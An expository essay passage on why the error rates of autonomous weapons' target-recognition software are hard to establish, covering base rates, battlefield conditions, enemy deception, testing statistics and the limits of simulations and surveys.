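Even a well-measured error rate may not hold in battle, partly because the mix of objects changes. Suppose software correctly recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks. In a test with 1,000 of each, it would attack 990 tanks and 10 tractors, so 1% of its attacks would be wrong. On a plain with 10 tanks and 1,000 tractors, the same software would attack about 10 of each, so half of its attacks would be wrong. A pilot with the same two rates would do just as badly, so a fair comparison would have to test both on the same mix of objects.

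Battle also changes these rates. Mud, smoke, a net or a metal cage welded over the turret can make a tank look unlike the pictures the software was trained on. If recognition of tanks fell to 60% and mistakes with tractors rose to 3%, the drones on that plain would attack 6 tanks and 30 tractors. Jamming can add errors unrelated to recognition. A drone that loses satellite navigation may drift from a trench line to a village and search there instead.

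Lewis and Ilachinski list less dramatic changes that can cause the same problem, such as a new building that is missing from the map, a warehouse that has become a place of worship, or a red cross that has weathered away on a hospital roof. They also point out that armed forces don't correct their models for predicting civilian casualties against the results of real strikes. The predictions that human planners already use have therefore never had the check that people now demand of autonomous weapons.

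An enemy will also look for the software's mistakes and use them. If drones ignored civilian vans, an army could move its soldiers in vans. The side using the drones would then have to let the soldiers pass or add vans to the target description, which would endanger every van driver in the area. If the software held fire whenever it detected a red cross, the enemy would have a reason to paint red crosses on ammunition stores. Laboratory tests can cover tricks the enemy has already used, but the error rate in the field also depends on new ones.

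Following the rules does not always prevent accidents. In 2018 CNA cited a study in which early self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the traffic rules but did not anticipate human drivers who broke them. Frightened civilians also behave unexpectedly, for example by speeding up at a checkpoint. The researchers could calculate a crash rate for the cars because the miles driven without a crash had been counted, and a comparable rate for weapons would require a count of uneventful encounters.

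Finding rare errors takes a lot of testing. If software makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and the result would apply only to conditions like those tested. Snow, a new kind of vehicle or a software update would require more testing. Human Rights Watch adds that simulations and formal methods, which check software mathematically, can only partly assess military AI because its workings are so opaque.

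Surveys and simulations are even further from measuring a casualty rate, because nobody is hurt in them. Drinkall assigned a number of casualties to each target, so the simulation's totals can't be evidence of how many people such strikes would kill. Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross measured how willing officers were to approve a strike. Estimating deaths from that would require the number of strikes proposed, the share that were mistaken, and the number of people near each target. If officers were 10% less likely to approve a proposal from software than one from an analyst, but the software made ten times as many proposals, they would approve nine times as many strikes from the software as from the analyst.
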